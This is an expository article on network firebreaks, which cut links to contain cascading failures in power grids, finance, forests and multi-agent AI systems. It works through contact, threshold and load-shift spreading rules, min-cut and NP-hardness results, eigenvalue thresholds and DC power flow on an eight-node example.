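# Firebreaks in networks: cutting links to contain cascading failures in power grids, finance, organisations and AI systems

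## What a firebreak in a network is and how failures spread

A firebreak in a network is a set of links that someone removes, or keeps ready to remove, so that a failure on one side does not reach the other. Grid operators open power lines to split a failing grid into separate areas. Lawmakers separate a bank's household deposits from its trading business. Engineers who run several AI agents together (programs built on language models that act on one another's messages) can block the channels between them. A cut can stop a failure that travels along links, but it can also leave the damage unchanged or bring down parts of the network that would otherwise have survived. The outcome depends largely on how the failure spreads.

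The vocabulary comes from graph theory. A node is a unit that can fail, such as a bank, a substation or an AI agent, and an edge is a link through which one unit can affect another. Nodes that share an edge are neighbours. Some edges run only one way. For example, a bank that lends to another loses money if the borrower collapses, but the borrower may lose very little if the lender collapses.

A cascade is a sequence of failures in which earlier failures cause later ones. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Failure dependence and cascading failures*, reviewed the engineering literature and found half a dozen names for this, including "domino effect" and "fault propagation". They also note that one component can depend on another without a cascade following, since the failure of one may only wear the other down. Most first failures do not spread. *Cascading failure propagation and perfect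 storms in interdependent infrastructures* reports 120,000 simulations of power-line outages in artificial power and water networks modelled on the city of Phoenix. In 89% of the simulations, the first outages caused no failures at substations or in the water system.

A cut is a set of edges whose removal separates two groups of nodes, and the minimum cut is the one with the lowest total edge weight. A standing firebreak is in place before anything fails, while an emergency firebreak is made after a failure begins. An emergency firebreak lets the network keep all its links in normal operation, but a person or relay has to detect the failure and cut the links faster than it spreads.

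### Three spreading rules on eight nodes

An example network has eight nodes in two groups, A (a1 to a4) and B (b1 to b4). Each node has an edge to the other three in its group. Two more edges, a1–b1 and a2–b2, join the groups and together form the cut between A and B. Suppose all of A fails.

Under a contact rule, each failed neighbour can pass on the failure on its own. Infectious diseases and computer worms spread roughly this way. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* uses the common name "simple contagion" for spread in which every contact carries the same, independent chance of infection. If transmission is certain, a1 causes b1 to fail, a2 causes b2 to fail, and b3 and b4 fail one step later. Cutting only one of the two ties into B doesn't protect the group, because the failure still enters through the other and reaches all of B. Saving the group requires cutting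 both. If each tie instead has a 30% chance of passing on the failure, cutting one reduces the chance that the failure enters B from 51% to 30%. Under a contact rule, removing an edge never helps the failure spread.

Under a threshold rule, a node fails once enough of its neighbours have failed, or once its losses exceed a limit. In the standard version, from *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), a node switches state when at least a set fraction of its neighbours have switched, and it never switches back. Watts stressed that, unlike in an epidemic, the effect of one failed neighbour depends on the state of the node's other neighbours.

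If the fraction is one half and A fails again, group B survives with both ties in place. Node b1 has four neighbours, a1 and the other three members of B. Only a1 has failed, and one quarter is less than one half, so b1 does not fail. The same is true of b2, while b3 and b4 have no failed neighbours. A firebreak between the groups is therefore not needed in this case.

A cautious operator who expects failures to enter at b1 might remove b1–b3 and b1–b4 to shield the rest of B. This leaves b1 with two neighbours, a1 and b2. Since a1 has failed, half of b1's neighbours have failed, so b1 fails. Two of b2's four neighbours, a2 and b1, have now failed, so b2 fails too. Nodes b3 and b4 are each left with two neighbours, b2 and each other. With b2 failed, both reach one half and fail, so the removals have caused all of B to fail.

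With all of A failed, the two rules give these outcomes for B:

| Edges removed | Contact rule, certain transmission | Threshold rule, one half |
|---|---|---|
| None | All of B fails | B survives |
| a1–b1 | All of B fails | B survives |
| a1–b1 and a2–b2 | B survives | B survives |
| b1–b3 and b1–b4 | All of B fails | All of B fails |
| b1–b3, b1–b4 and a2–b2 | All of B fails | Only b1 fails |
| b1–b3, b1–b4 and a1–b1 | All of B fails | B survives |

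A theorem in Easley and Kleinberg (2010), *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, explains the right-hand column. They call a set of nodes a cluster of density p if every node in it has at least a fraction p of its neighbours inside the set. They prove that a cascade with threshold q stops short of the whole network if, and only if, the nodes outside the initial failures contain a cluster denser than 1 − q. Such a cluster stops the cascade because the first member to fail would need at least a fraction q of its neighbours to have failed already, all of them outside the cluster, and less than a fraction q of its neighbours are outside. In the intact network, B has density 3/4, which is above 1 − q = 1/2. Once b1 loses two inner edges, only half of its neighbours lie inside B, and no other set of B's nodes has a density above 1/2.

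The example depends on two details. First, Watts, like Easley and Kleinberg, has a node fail when the failed fraction of its neighbours reaches the threshold, so b1 fails at exactly one half. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025), a broad review of the field, states that the fraction must exceed the threshold, and under that rule b1 would have survived. The second detail, which matters more in practice, is that the threshold is a share of the neighbours. If a node needed two failed neighbours to fail, however many healthy ones it had, b1 would still have only one after the operator's removals, and B would survive. A bank that fails when its losses exceed its capital is closer to this fixed-number rule, since dropping a sound borrower does not in itself increase the loss on a bad one.

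The same contrast appears in large random networks, where extra edges make contact spread easier and threshold cascades harder. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, gives the conditions for networks in which nodes have about k neighbours each. A failure that spreads by contact can reach a large part of the network if its spreading rate exceeds 1/k, and a threshold cascade can do so if the threshold is below 1/k. Raising k from four to eight therefore lowers the rate that contact spread must exceed from one quarter to one eighth. A threshold cascade then needs nodes fragile enough to fail when just one of their eight neighbours has failed.

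Watts found that large threshold cascades occur only when a network's connectivity is within a certain range. A failure can't spread far if there are too few links, and if there are too many, each node has enough healthy neighbours to keep it from failing. Cutting links in a dense network can therefore make large cascades possible by bringing its connectivity down into that range. In simulations near the upper end of the range, cascades were either small or very large, with little in between, so a long run of harmless failures gave poor warning of a very large cascade.

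Under a load-shift rule, nodes or edges carry something, such as electric current, data traffic or freight, and when one of them fails its load moves to the survivors and may overload them. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, turned this into a simple procedure:

1. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path between them, and the load on a node is the number of such paths that run through it.
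2. Each node gets a capacity of (1 + α) times its starting load, where α is the spare margin.
3. One node fails, the shortest paths change, and with them the loads.
4. Any node now above its capacity fails too, and the calculation repeats until no node is over its limit.

Suppose all eight nodes are working again and A sends 10 units of power to B, 5 over each tie. Each tie has a rating of 6, which in Motter and Lai's notation is a margin of α = 0.2. If one tie fails or is opened as a precaution, all 10 units move to the other, which trips, meaning that its protective equipment disconnects it. It would have needed a rating of 10, or α = 1, to hold. Group B is now 10 units short, and if its own generators cannot cover the gap, the failures continue inside B. Opening both ties on purpose also cuts off the 10 units, but the operator can choose when to do it, so B can first cut its demand or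 start up reserves. Opening only one tie is therefore the worst choice here, whereas under the contact rule it just didn't help.

How far such a cascade spreads depends on how unevenly the load is distributed as well as on the margin. In Motter and Lai's simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, where a few hubs carried very heavy loads, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes at α = 0.2 shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. A network of the same size in which every node had exactly three edges had no cascade even at α = 0.05. Because the shortest paths can change anywhere in the network, the next node to fail need not be a neighbour of the last one, and a firebreak around the first failure may not contain the cascade.

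### Common causes

Some groups of failures look like cascades but do not spread from one node to another. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines common cause failures as failures of several items that would otherwise be considered independent, resulting from a single cause. That cause might be a heatwave that hits every substation in a region or a faulty software update that reaches every machine in a company. If all eight nodes in the example network run the same defective program, they will all fail when the defect is triggered, even if the ties between them have been cut.

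We can tell a cascading failure from a common cause failure by asking whether b1 would have failed even if A had kept working. If so, cutting edges between A and B could not have saved it. The order of events is a poor guide, because a common cause can make nodes fail at different times, which looks like a failure spreading from one to the next. The IEC adds that the possibility of common cause failures makes redundancy less effective. A spare with the same flaw as the original can fail from the same cause. Variety among the nodes helps, as does removing the cause. Real events often combine both kinds of failure, as when a storm takes down several lines at once and the load they carried then overloads others. In those cases, a firebreak can contain only the damage that spreads after the initial failures.

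### What a cut costs

The more obvious drawback of cutting a link is lost service. Links carry power, credit, goods or information, and in the load-shift example, opening both ties deprives B of 10 units whether or not A was about to fail. A standing firebreak causes this loss all the time, even when nothing is going wrong and during the many failures that would have stopped on their own.

Cutting links also removes mutual support, a loss that is easier to overlook because it shows up only under stress. Under a threshold rule based on shares, each healthy neighbour helps to keep a node below its limit, and b1 lost this support along with its two inner edges. Under a load-shift rule, a parallel line can carry load shifted from a failed one. Motter and Lai remark that networks with more links can resist cascades better, and that the money for building them limits how many can be added. Zhao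 and colleagues list adding links among the strategies for decoupling components, next to physical barriers and safety distances, because an extra link can make a unit depend less on any single neighbour. Making parts less dependent on one another therefore sometimes means adding edges between them rather than removing them.

Cutting links does the least of this second kind of harm when failures spread by contact, because a healthy neighbour then gives no protection. Contact spread is therefore the setting best suited to firebreaks, and it is also where the forestry metaphor comes from.

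### Embers and missing links

In forestry, a firebreak is a strip or block of land that crews have cleared of anything that burns, or a natural gap such as a lake. Land managers use standing breaks to divide a landscape into compartments, and during a fire crews may burn off the vegetation along a break before the front arrives. *Effectiveness of firebreaks* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well breaks work. They can slow or stop fires in moderate conditions, and wider, well-placed breaks do better, but fires often breach them in extreme fire weather. In southern California, firebreaks stopped only 28% of the large fires of 2017 to 2020. In western Arnhem Land in northern Australia, about 73% of the fires between 1998 and 2001 fully or partly crossed the breaks. In simulations, a planned national network in Portugal made large fires 13% rarer, but more than 35% of those that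 still occurred crossed it.

The main reason is that strong updraughts carry embers of burning bark and twigs over the gap and drop them on unburnt fuel beyond it. Recommended widths run from 2 metres in parts of Australia to 200 metres in Canada, but embers in southeastern Australia travelled 0.9 kilometres on average and up to 13.9 kilometres. In 2023 a Canadian fire crossed Okanagan Lake, which is nearly 3 kilometres wide. Zong and colleagues also report that very wide breaks can let in wind and dry out the fuel nearby, making the fire burn harder.

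An ember corresponds to a real edge that is missing from the map the planner used to choose the cut. *Controlling Cascading Failure* observes that some dependencies between infrastructure systems are "no less real if not as visible" as the obvious reliance on electricity. Artime and colleagues give the example of the 2003 Italian blackout, in which the outage disabled parts of the internet's communication networks and the loss of communications led to further failures in the grid. A map of the power lines alone would not have shown these dependencies.

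The harm done by an edge missing from the map again depends on the rule by which failure spreads. Suppose that a3 and b4 share an unmapped control link. If contact always spreads failure, an operator who cuts both known ties still loses all of B. If a node fails only when at least half its neighbours have failed, b4 holds because only one of its four neighbours has failed. A forester can partly guard against embers by widening the strip, but cutting more known edges in a network does not remove an unknown one, so the remedy is mostly to map the network better.

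### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof can show exactly which cut works under a stated rule, but not whether a given bank or substation follows that rule. Simulations have the same limitation, although they can handle larger and messier networks and let a researcher replay one cascade with and without the cut. *Removing Nodes in a Network Can Protect Against Cascading Failures* (*Physics Today*, 2004) records an early dispute over whether such a model matched real power systems. The physicist Adilson Motter had proposed stopping overload cascades by quickly shutting down lightly used nodes, which the magazine compared to foresters' firebreaks. George Verghese, an engineer at MIT, replied that power systems do not send a packet from every node to every other, that real currents obey circuit laws and can shift in unexpected ways, and that the prescription might change once the model included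 this. Fire research has had the same problem. According to Zong and colleagues, many fire models treat embers poorly and can therefore overestimate how well firebreaks work.

Records of real blackouts, bank failures and computing outages reflect every hidden link and the way failures actually spread, but they don't show what would have happened if the operator had left the links in place. They are also hard to compare with one another, because people tend to cut links when conditions are already bad. For example, the Californian figure of 28% does not measure the effect of the cleared strips alone, because the outcome also depended heavily on weather, fire intensity and the work of the crews.

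Researchers can run the same group of AI agents many times, with a channel open or closed, and compare how many failures occur. But these groups are usually small and their tasks artificial, so the results apply to a deployed system only to the extent that its agents pass on failures in the same way and its actual links are known.

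## Mathematics of cutting links when failure passes from neighbour to neighbour

If a failure crosses every link it meets, a computer can quickly find the smallest set of links to cut to separate a known failed group from a known group to protect, even in a very large network. The problem becomes much harder when nobody knows where the failure will start and too few links can be cut for a full separation. It is also harder, for a different reason, when nodes fail only after several of their neighbours have.

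### The cheapest cut between two known groups

The method grew out of T. Harris's question about how much traffic can run steadily between two cities when every link in the rail network has a limited capacity. Ford and Fulkerson took up the problem in *Maximal Flow Through a Network*. The RAND Corporation report that prompted their work concerned the Soviet railways and stayed secret for decades; the mathematician Alexander Schrijver later reviewed it. In *Notes on Linear Programming*, Ford and Fulkerson (1954) proved what is now called the max-flow min-cut theorem: the largest possible flow between two points equals the total capacity of the minimum cut between them.

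Half of the theorem is easy to see. Everything that flows from one side to the other has to pass through any cut between them, so no flow can be larger than the smallest cut. The other half follows from the way an algorithm builds up the flow. For a firebreak, the capacity of an edge stands for the cost of removing it, and the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Find a path from the failed group to the protected group on which every edge has spare capacity.
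2. Send as much flow along it as its tightest edge allows.
3. Repeat with new paths, which may also cancel flow from earlier ones by running against it.
4. When no such path remains, mark every node that spare capacity still connects to the failed group. The edges leading out of the marked set are the minimum cut.

Each of those last edges must be full, or the node beyond it would be marked too. The flow therefore equals the total capacity of the cut edges, and no cut can have a smaller capacity. If the algorithm always picks a path with the fewest edges, its running time grows no faster than the number of nodes times the square of the number of edges.

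In the earlier eight-node graph, A and B are fully connected groups of four. Suppose each edge inside a group costs 2 to remove, and the ties a1–b1 and a2–b2 cost 3 and 4. Node a4 has failed and the operator wants to protect B. The algorithm can send 2 units along a4–a1–b1, 2 along a4–a2–b2 and 2 along a4–a3–a2–b2. This fills all three of a4's edges, so the search ends with only a4 marked. The cheapest firebreak is to isolate a4 at a cost of 6, which also saves the other three members of A.

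If a1 has failed instead, cutting the two ties costs 7, compared with 9 for isolating a1. Cutting the ties is also the best choice if any or all of the nodes in A may have failed. Knowing that the failure is at a4 therefore reduces the cost only from 7 to 6, but it lets us protect three more nodes.

A complete cut also protects B under a threshold rule, but it may be unnecessary. In the earlier example with a threshold of one half, B needed no firebreak.

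### Unknown starting points and fixed budgets

Planners of standing firebreaks rarely know where a failure will begin, and they usually have a fixed sum to spend. Demange, Di Fonso and colleagues (2021), in *A graph theoretical approach to the firebreak locating problem*, studied this situation with forest fires in mind. In their firebreak location problem, each node has a value and a probability of catching fire by itself, and each edge has a removal cost and a probability of passing the fire on. The spreading rule is a contact rule. The planner picks a set of edges H to remove, within the budget, so as to make the expected loss as small as possible:

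risk(H) = Σ P(I) · P(S) · (total value of the nodes that I can reach through S)

The sum covers every possible set I of nodes that ignite and every possible set S of remaining edges that carry the fire. With no edges removed, the eight-node graph has 14 edges, which gives 2^(8+14) = 2^22 combinations, or about 4.2 million. Each additional edge doubles that number. Calculating the risk exactly is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A planner can estimate the risk by simulating many fires, but may be unable to compare even two proposed firebreaks exactly.

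If the fire is certain to cross every remaining edge, the calculation becomes simple. A node burns unless every node with a path to it, itself included, fails to ignite:

P(x burns) = 1 − Π (1 − P(t ignites)), over all nodes t with a path to x

Suppose that each of the eight nodes ignites with probability 10% and has a value of 1, and that the removal costs are 2, 3 and 4 as before. With no firebreak, the expected loss is 4.56 nodes. A budget of 5 does not reduce this loss, because it is too small to separate any node from the rest. A budget of 6 is enough to isolate one node, such as a4, which reduces the expected loss to 3.75. A budget of 7 is enough to remove both ties, which reduces it to 2.75.

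These jumps are part of why the problem is hard. Removing either tie alone gains nothing, so choosing the most useful single link at each step gives no reason to cut either one first. When the starting point is unknown and ignitions are rare and equally likely everywhere, the expected loss is roughly each node's ignition probability times the sum of the squared compartment sizes. That sum is 32 for two compartments of four nodes and 50 for compartments of seven and one. The best plan therefore tends towards compartments of equal size, but splitting a network evenly with a fixed number of cuts is also known to be hard.

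Demange and colleagues proved that the version in which spread is certain is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed firebreak meets a given target, but no one knows a fast method for finding one in every case, meaning one whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the network's size. Such a method would also yield fast methods for many other problems that have none known. The result holds even for networks that can be drawn flat without crossing edges, where no node has more than four neighbours and all edges cost the same to cut. This matters for forests because a map of neighbouring plots of land has no crossings. Earlier work by the same group covered networks in which any two plots within a fixed distance share an edge, a natural model of spread by embers, and that version is also NP-complete.

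A tight budget can make the problem hard even when the starting point is known. Consider a star with a burning node in the centre and an edge from it to each outer node. Suppose the outer nodes have values of 9, 5, 5 and 5, cutting each edge uses as much of the budget as the value of its outer node, and the budget is 15. Cutting off the most valuable node first saves a total of 14, while the best choice, cutting off the three nodes with value 5, saves 15. With many outer nodes, this becomes the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-complete.

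The problem is hard on a star only because the costs and values can be very large numbers. Demange and colleagues give an exact method for trees (networks without loops) when the budget is a modest whole number and the planner knows which nodes are burning. The method works up from the outermost branches, recording the best way to spend each possible share of the budget in each branch. Its running time grows with the number of nodes times the square of the budget.

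### Removing nodes instead of edges

In *The Firebreak Problem*, Barnetson, Burgess and colleagues (2019) studied a version in which the fire starts at a known node and always spreads to neighbouring nodes. The planner may fortify k other nodes so that the fire cannot pass through them, and wants to save as many of the remaining nodes as possible. In the eight-node graph with a fire at a4, fortifying a1 and a2 saves all of B, but fortifying any single node saves only that node.

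This problem is also NP-complete, even on bipartite graphs, whose nodes fall into two groups with edges only between the groups, and on split graphs, in which one group is fully connected and the other has no internal edges. But it is easy when no node has more than some fixed number of neighbours. If k is large enough to fortify every neighbour of the burning node, doing so stops the fire at once. Otherwise, k is smaller than that fixed number, and a computer can try every set of k nodes in a reasonable time.

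The same argument works for removing edges of equal cost. If the starting node is known and has few neighbours, the planner can always isolate it by cutting all its links. Uncertainty about the start removes that option, because a standing firebreak has to work for all the possible starts at once. Demange and colleagues found this version of the problem computationally hard on networks with at most four neighbours per node.

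On a tree, the planner fortifies the neighbours of the fire that have the most nodes behind them. Barnetson and colleagues show that the problem is also easy on networks of low treewidth. Treewidth measures how far a network departs from a tree. A tree has a treewidth of 1, and adding a few loops raises it only slightly. If the treewidth is below a fixed limit, a computer can solve the problem in time proportional to the number of nodes, although the constant of proportionality can be enormous.

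### Cutting when nodes need two failed neighbours

Under the contact rule, the minimum cut solves the problem of protecting a known group from a known failure. In *Local treewidth of random and noisy graphs*, Mehta and Reichman (2022) proved that the same problem is NP-complete under a threshold rule in which a node fails once two of its neighbours have failed. They call the problem of removing as few edges as possible so that no protected node fails "stopping contagion". It remains NP-complete with only two initial failures and one protected node.

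The proof shows the source of the difficulty using a network in which each intermediate node has edges to two failed nodes, and each protected node has edges to two intermediates. Removing one edge between an intermediate and a failed node keeps the intermediate from failing, which saves every protected node connected to it. The planner therefore wants the smallest set of intermediates that includes at least one neighbour of every protected node. This is the vertex cover problem, a classic NP-complete problem. Under the contact rule, saving one intermediate would not save the protected nodes connected to it, because each could still fail through its other neighbour.

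The threshold here is a fixed number, so the only difficulty is finding the smallest set of links to remove. If the threshold were a share of the neighbours, the planner would also have to avoid harmful cuts like the one that brought down group B earlier.

A threshold of two also makes many networks resistant before anyone cuts a link. Mehta and Reichman prove that on a tree, or on several separate trees, k initial failures cause fewer than k others. Each new failure needs at least two edges to nodes that have already failed, so if F more nodes fail, there are at least 2F edges among the k + F failed nodes. Trees have fewer edges than nodes, so 2F is less than k + F, and F is less than k. Under the contact rule, a single failure would take down the whole tree if transmission were certain.

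They then add a few random long-distance edges to a tree whose nodes have a limited number of neighbours. If the initial failures are few compared with the size of the network, the total number of failures is still at most a constant multiple of the initial number, even if an adversary chooses where they start. In a contact process, where a single failed neighbour can pass on the failure, these edges could start new outbreaks far away. Here a node needs two failed neighbours, and it rarely has two long-distance edges to the failed part of the network. Because the damage stays small and the affected part is almost a tree, exact methods for stopping contagion run faster on these networks than the best known methods for the worst case, though still not in polynomial time.

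The exact results so far compare as follows:

| Problem | Spreading rule | Hard even for | Exact solution feasible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate a known failure from a known group by removing edges | Contact, certain | – | All networks |
| Least expected loss on a fixed budget, removing edges | Contact, certain | Stars with large costs and values; flat maps with at most four neighbours per node | Trees with a known start and a modest budget |
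| Save the most nodes by fortifying k others, known start | Contact, certain | Bipartite and split graphs | Trees, low treewidth, few neighbours per node |
| Keep a known group from failing by removing edges | Two failed neighbours | Two initial failures and one protected node | Low treewidth with limited numbers of neighbours |

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and planners can often do well with a heuristic, which finds good firebreaks but does not guarantee that they are the best possible. Demange's group worked with a fire agency in Corsica to build a heuristic into a web application, and called the first results very encouraging.

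### Making an outbreak die out

The models so far assume that a failed node stays failed. In many systems, a node can be repaired and then fail again, as when a technician cleans an infected computer that later catches the same worm. The standard model of this is the SIS model of epidemics (susceptible, infected, susceptible), in which infected nodes infect each neighbour at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. A planner may not need to split the network into separate parts, because the outbreak ends by itself if nodes recover faster than they infect others.

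The condition comes from the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j share an edge and a 0 if they don't. Early in an outbreak, when few nodes are infected, the probability x_i that node i is infected changes at a rate of approximately

dx_i/dt = β Σ_j A_ij x_j − γ x_i

The first term is infection arriving from the neighbours and the second is recovery. An eigenvector of A is a pattern of values over the nodes that keeps its shape when A multiplies it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which A scales it. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue, λ, soon dominates and grows at rate βλ − γ. The outbreak dies out if this rate is negative, that is, if β/γ is below 1/λ. Xian, Yang and colleagues (2020) use the same threshold for a discrete-time version in *The optimal edge for containing the spreading of SIS model*.

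Reducing λ therefore makes it easier for outbreaks to die out. Restrepo, Ott and Hunt (2006), in *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links*, worked out how much each edge contributes. Let u be the eigenvector that belongs to λ, scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1. Removing an edge changes the matrix by ΔA, the eigenvalue by Δλ and the eigenvector by Δu, so that

(A + ΔA)(u + Δu) = (λ + Δλ)(u + Δu)

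Multiplying both sides by uᵀ from the left and dropping products of two small changes leaves Δλ ≈ uᵀ ΔA u. For an edge that runs both ways between i and j, the matrix ΔA has a −1 in two places, so λ falls by about 2 · u_i · u_j. The best edges to remove join two nodes with large entries in u, which tend to be well-connected nodes with well-connected neighbours. For two-way edges, the true fall is never larger than the formula's estimate.

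In the eight-node graph, with every edge now counting equally, λ is 3.56. The entries of u are 0.39 for the four nodes with a tie and 0.31 for the other four. The formula predicts a fall of 0.31 for removing a tie, and exactly the same for removing a1–a2 or b1–b2. The true values after one or two removals are:

| Edges removed | Largest eigenvalue | Outbreaks die out if β/γ is below | Can an outbreak in A reach B? |
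|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 0.28 | Yes |
| a1–b1 | 3.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
| a1–b1 and a2–b2 | 3 | 0.33 | No |
| a1–a2 and b1–b2 | 3 | 0.33 | Yes |

Removing a1–a2 and b1–b2 leaves every node with exactly three neighbours, and so does cutting the two ties, which is why both give an eigenvalue of 3. If β/γ is 0.32, either pair of removals is enough to make outbreaks die out. If it is 0.5, neither is, and the two networks then behave very differently. With the ties cut, an outbreak that starts in A can persist there but never reaches B. With the inner edges cut, it can spread through all eight nodes. (In a network this small, chance would eventually end any outbreak, so the threshold is a better guide for large networks.)

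Making an outbreak die out and confining it are therefore separate aims, and a planner has to choose between them before ranking edges. The difference grows with the size of the groups. Two fully connected groups of 50 nodes joined by a single edge have a largest eigenvalue of about 49.02. Cutting that edge lowers the eigenvalue to 49, which barely helps an outbreak die out, but it halves the number of nodes the outbreak can reach.

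Restrepo and colleagues tested the related formula for removing nodes on a yeast protein network, a map of the internet and a university's email network. Removing nodes in order of their effect on λ lowered it much faster than removing the nodes with the most links first. In the email network, many nodes with only a few links had a far larger effect on λ than some of the best-connected ones. They measured λ rather than the size of simulated outbreaks, so their test is relevant to whether spread dies out, but not to how far it goes if it doesn't.

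Above the threshold, the best edge to remove also depends on how infectious the failure is. In simulations on two artificial networks with a few highly connected hubs, Xian and colleagues compared three ways to choose a single edge. Picking the edge whose ends had the most links worked well just above the threshold but quickly got worse as the infection rate rose. Picking the edge that lay on the most shortest paths worked at only a few infection rates. A formula that combined the network's structure with the infection and recovery rates did well throughout. An operator who knows the network's structure but not these rates may therefore choose the wrong edge.

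Finding the set of edges, of a fixed size, whose removal lowers λ the most is NP-hard. The usual approach is to remove one edge, recalculate u and choose again.

### Which networks resist threshold cascades

The eigenvalue has no such role under a threshold rule, where failed neighbours do not act independently. When a node fails once a given share of its neighbours have failed, Easley and Kleinberg's cluster theorem gives the condition for confining the failures. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) gives a matching condition for nodes that fail once r neighbours have failed. Every set of m initial failures will bring down a whole network of n nodes if and only if every group of up to n − m nodes contains at least one node with r or more neighbours outside the group.

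A planner can therefore protect a group by cutting only enough links to leave each member with fewer than r neighbours outside it. The paper describes a network in which every node has many links, yet one half of the nodes can fail without the failure spreading to the other half at any threshold above one. Group B in the eight-node graph has the same protection when r is 2.

How the links are arranged can matter as much as how many there are. *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (2010) studies networks in which a node fails once a set share of its neighbours has failed. It compares them by their contagion threshold, the highest such share at which a small initial failure can still spread through a very large network. In a random network where every node has eight links, this is typically one eighth, the lowest possible value. Another known network with eight links per node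 reaches three eighths, so failure can spread there even when nodes are about three times as sturdy. A node close to the first failure usually has only one failed neighbour in a random network, but several of its neighbours can fail together where neighbourhoods overlap.

A specially built network can be safer than a randomly wired one. If one node in nine has four links and the rest have three, a random network typically has a contagion threshold of one third, but a specially built network with similar numbers of links has a threshold of only one quarter.

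In *Which Networks Are Least Susceptible to Cascading Failures?*, Blume and co-authors (2011) ask which network is safest when nodes differ in sturdiness and the planner knows only how likely each level of sturdiness is. Each node has a random threshold, which is the number of failed neighbours needed to make it fail. A node with a threshold of zero fails unprovoked. The paper compares networks in which all nodes have the same number of links, and judges each network by the failure probability of the node most likely to fail. For two links per node, it proves that the best network is always either a set of separate triangles or an endless chain. Which of the two is better depends on the threshold probabilities in a complicated way. For three links per node, at least three different networks are best for different threshold probabilities, and one of them is neither a fully connected group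 nor a tree.

When each node has two links, whether a chain or a triangle is safer depends on how many nodes fail after just one neighbour has failed. If 1% of nodes fail on their own, 20% fail once one neighbour has failed, and the remaining 79% fail only once both have, a node's chance of failing is about 1.5% in a chain and 1.7% in a triangle. If the share that fails after one neighbour rises to 60%, the chance is about 4.0% in a chain and 2.7% in a triangle.

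Triangles act as compartments because a failure can reach at most three nodes. But inside a triangle, one failure can take down a fragile neighbour, and the two together can then take down a sturdy node. In a chain, a sturdy node's two neighbours are on opposite sides of it and fail independently. Small closed compartments therefore protect well when many nodes are fragile, but can be worse than open chains when most are sturdy. Both networks have the same number of links, so a planner cannot tell which is safer just from how many links each node has.

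### Map, rule and time

Under the contact rule, a minimum cut requires a complete map, because one missing edge can let the failure through, as the unmapped link between a3 and b4 did earlier. The eigenvalue method also requires the whole network, because every entry of u depends on all the others. Restrepo and colleagues point out that counting each node's links takes less information. In epidemics, immunising a random neighbour of a randomly chosen node takes even less. This method tends to find well-connected nodes without any map, but it cannot guarantee that a particular group is safe.

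An error about the spreading rule can do as much harm as an error on the map. With all of A failed and the removal costs of 2, 3 and 4, protecting B costs 7 under the contact rule with certain transmission, and nothing if nodes fail only when two neighbours have failed. An operator who wrongly assumes the first rule spends 7 units and loses the service of the cut ties for no benefit, while one who wrongly assumes the second loses all of B.

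The proofs also assume that the failure does not spread while the operator finds and makes the cut. In a related problem, known as firefighting, the fire advances after each round of defence, whereas Barnetson and colleagues allow a single response before any spread. In the eight-node graph, delay raises the cost of an emergency firebreak and reduces the number of nodes it saves. Suppose that a4 fails and the failure crosses every available edge once per step. An immediate cut costs 6 and saves seven nodes. One step later, all of A has failed, and cutting the ties costs 7 and saves four nodes. After a second step, b1 and b2 have also failed, and saving b3 and b4 requires cutting four inner edges, at a cost of 8. After a third step, every node has failed.

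## Mathematics of cutting lines when load shifts to the survivors

When load shifts to the surviving lines, the next failure may be far from the first. A cut can still contain the cascade, even if it leaves the two sides partly connected. In a power grid, engineers can keep the effects of a line failure on one side by opening all the tie lines between the two sides, by opening all but one, or by adding tie lines in the right pattern.

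### How power redistributes

Unlike the load in Motter and Lai's model, which follows the shortest paths, real current divides among all the available paths. The usual simplified model that respects this is DC power flow. It has two equations:

f_ij = b_ij (θ_i − θ_j)

p_i = Σ_j f_ij

Here p_i is the power that node i feeds into the grid (negative if the node consumes power), and f_ij is the flow from i to j. The angle θ_i measures how far the alternating voltage at node i runs ahead of a common reference, and the susceptance b_ij measures how easily the line carries power. The first equation means that power flows from larger angles to smaller ones, and the second means that whatever a node feeds in must leave over its lines.

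The grid in this model still carries alternating current (AC). The model's name comes from its equations, which look like those of a direct-current circuit. They ignore losses, treat voltage levels as fixed, and assume that the voltage angles at the two ends of a line differ only slightly.

Together the equations give p = Lθ, where L is a matrix built from the susceptances. If generation equals consumption, this determines every flow. Operators can change what the generators produce and which lines are in service, but they cannot directly choose the path the power takes.

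Now suppose a line fails while carrying F units from node r to node s. Generation and consumption stay the same, but the matrix becomes L′. Subtracting the old equations from the new ones gives

L′Δθ = Fν

where ν is +1 at r, −1 at s and 0 elsewhere. The flows therefore change exactly as if someone had fed F extra units into the surviving network at r and taken them out at s. Those units spread over every path from r to s, however long.

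Let every line in the eight-node graph have a susceptance of 1. Node a1 generates 19 units and a2 consumes 9, while b1 generates 9 and b2 consumes 19. Group A has a surplus of 10, which it sends to B at 5 units per tie, as in the earlier load-shift example. The line a1–a2 carries 7 units. If it fails, 5 of them reach a2 through a3 and a4. The other 2 cross into B over a1–b1, pass through B and return over a2–b2. This detour raises the flow on a1–b1 to 7 units and lowers the flow on a2–b2 to 3, because it runs against the existing flow there. With the earlier ratings of 6, a1–b1 trips and a2–b2 follows, so the failure of a line inside A cuts off B's whole supply from A.

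Guo, Liang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* that, as long as the grid stays connected, one line's failure can change the flow on another only if some loop runs through both without visiting any node twice. The loop a1–a2–b2–b1 links a1–a2 to the ties and to b1–b2. In large grids such loops can be very long. Guo and colleagues point to the 1996 blackout in the western United States, in which some successive failures were hundreds of kilometres apart.

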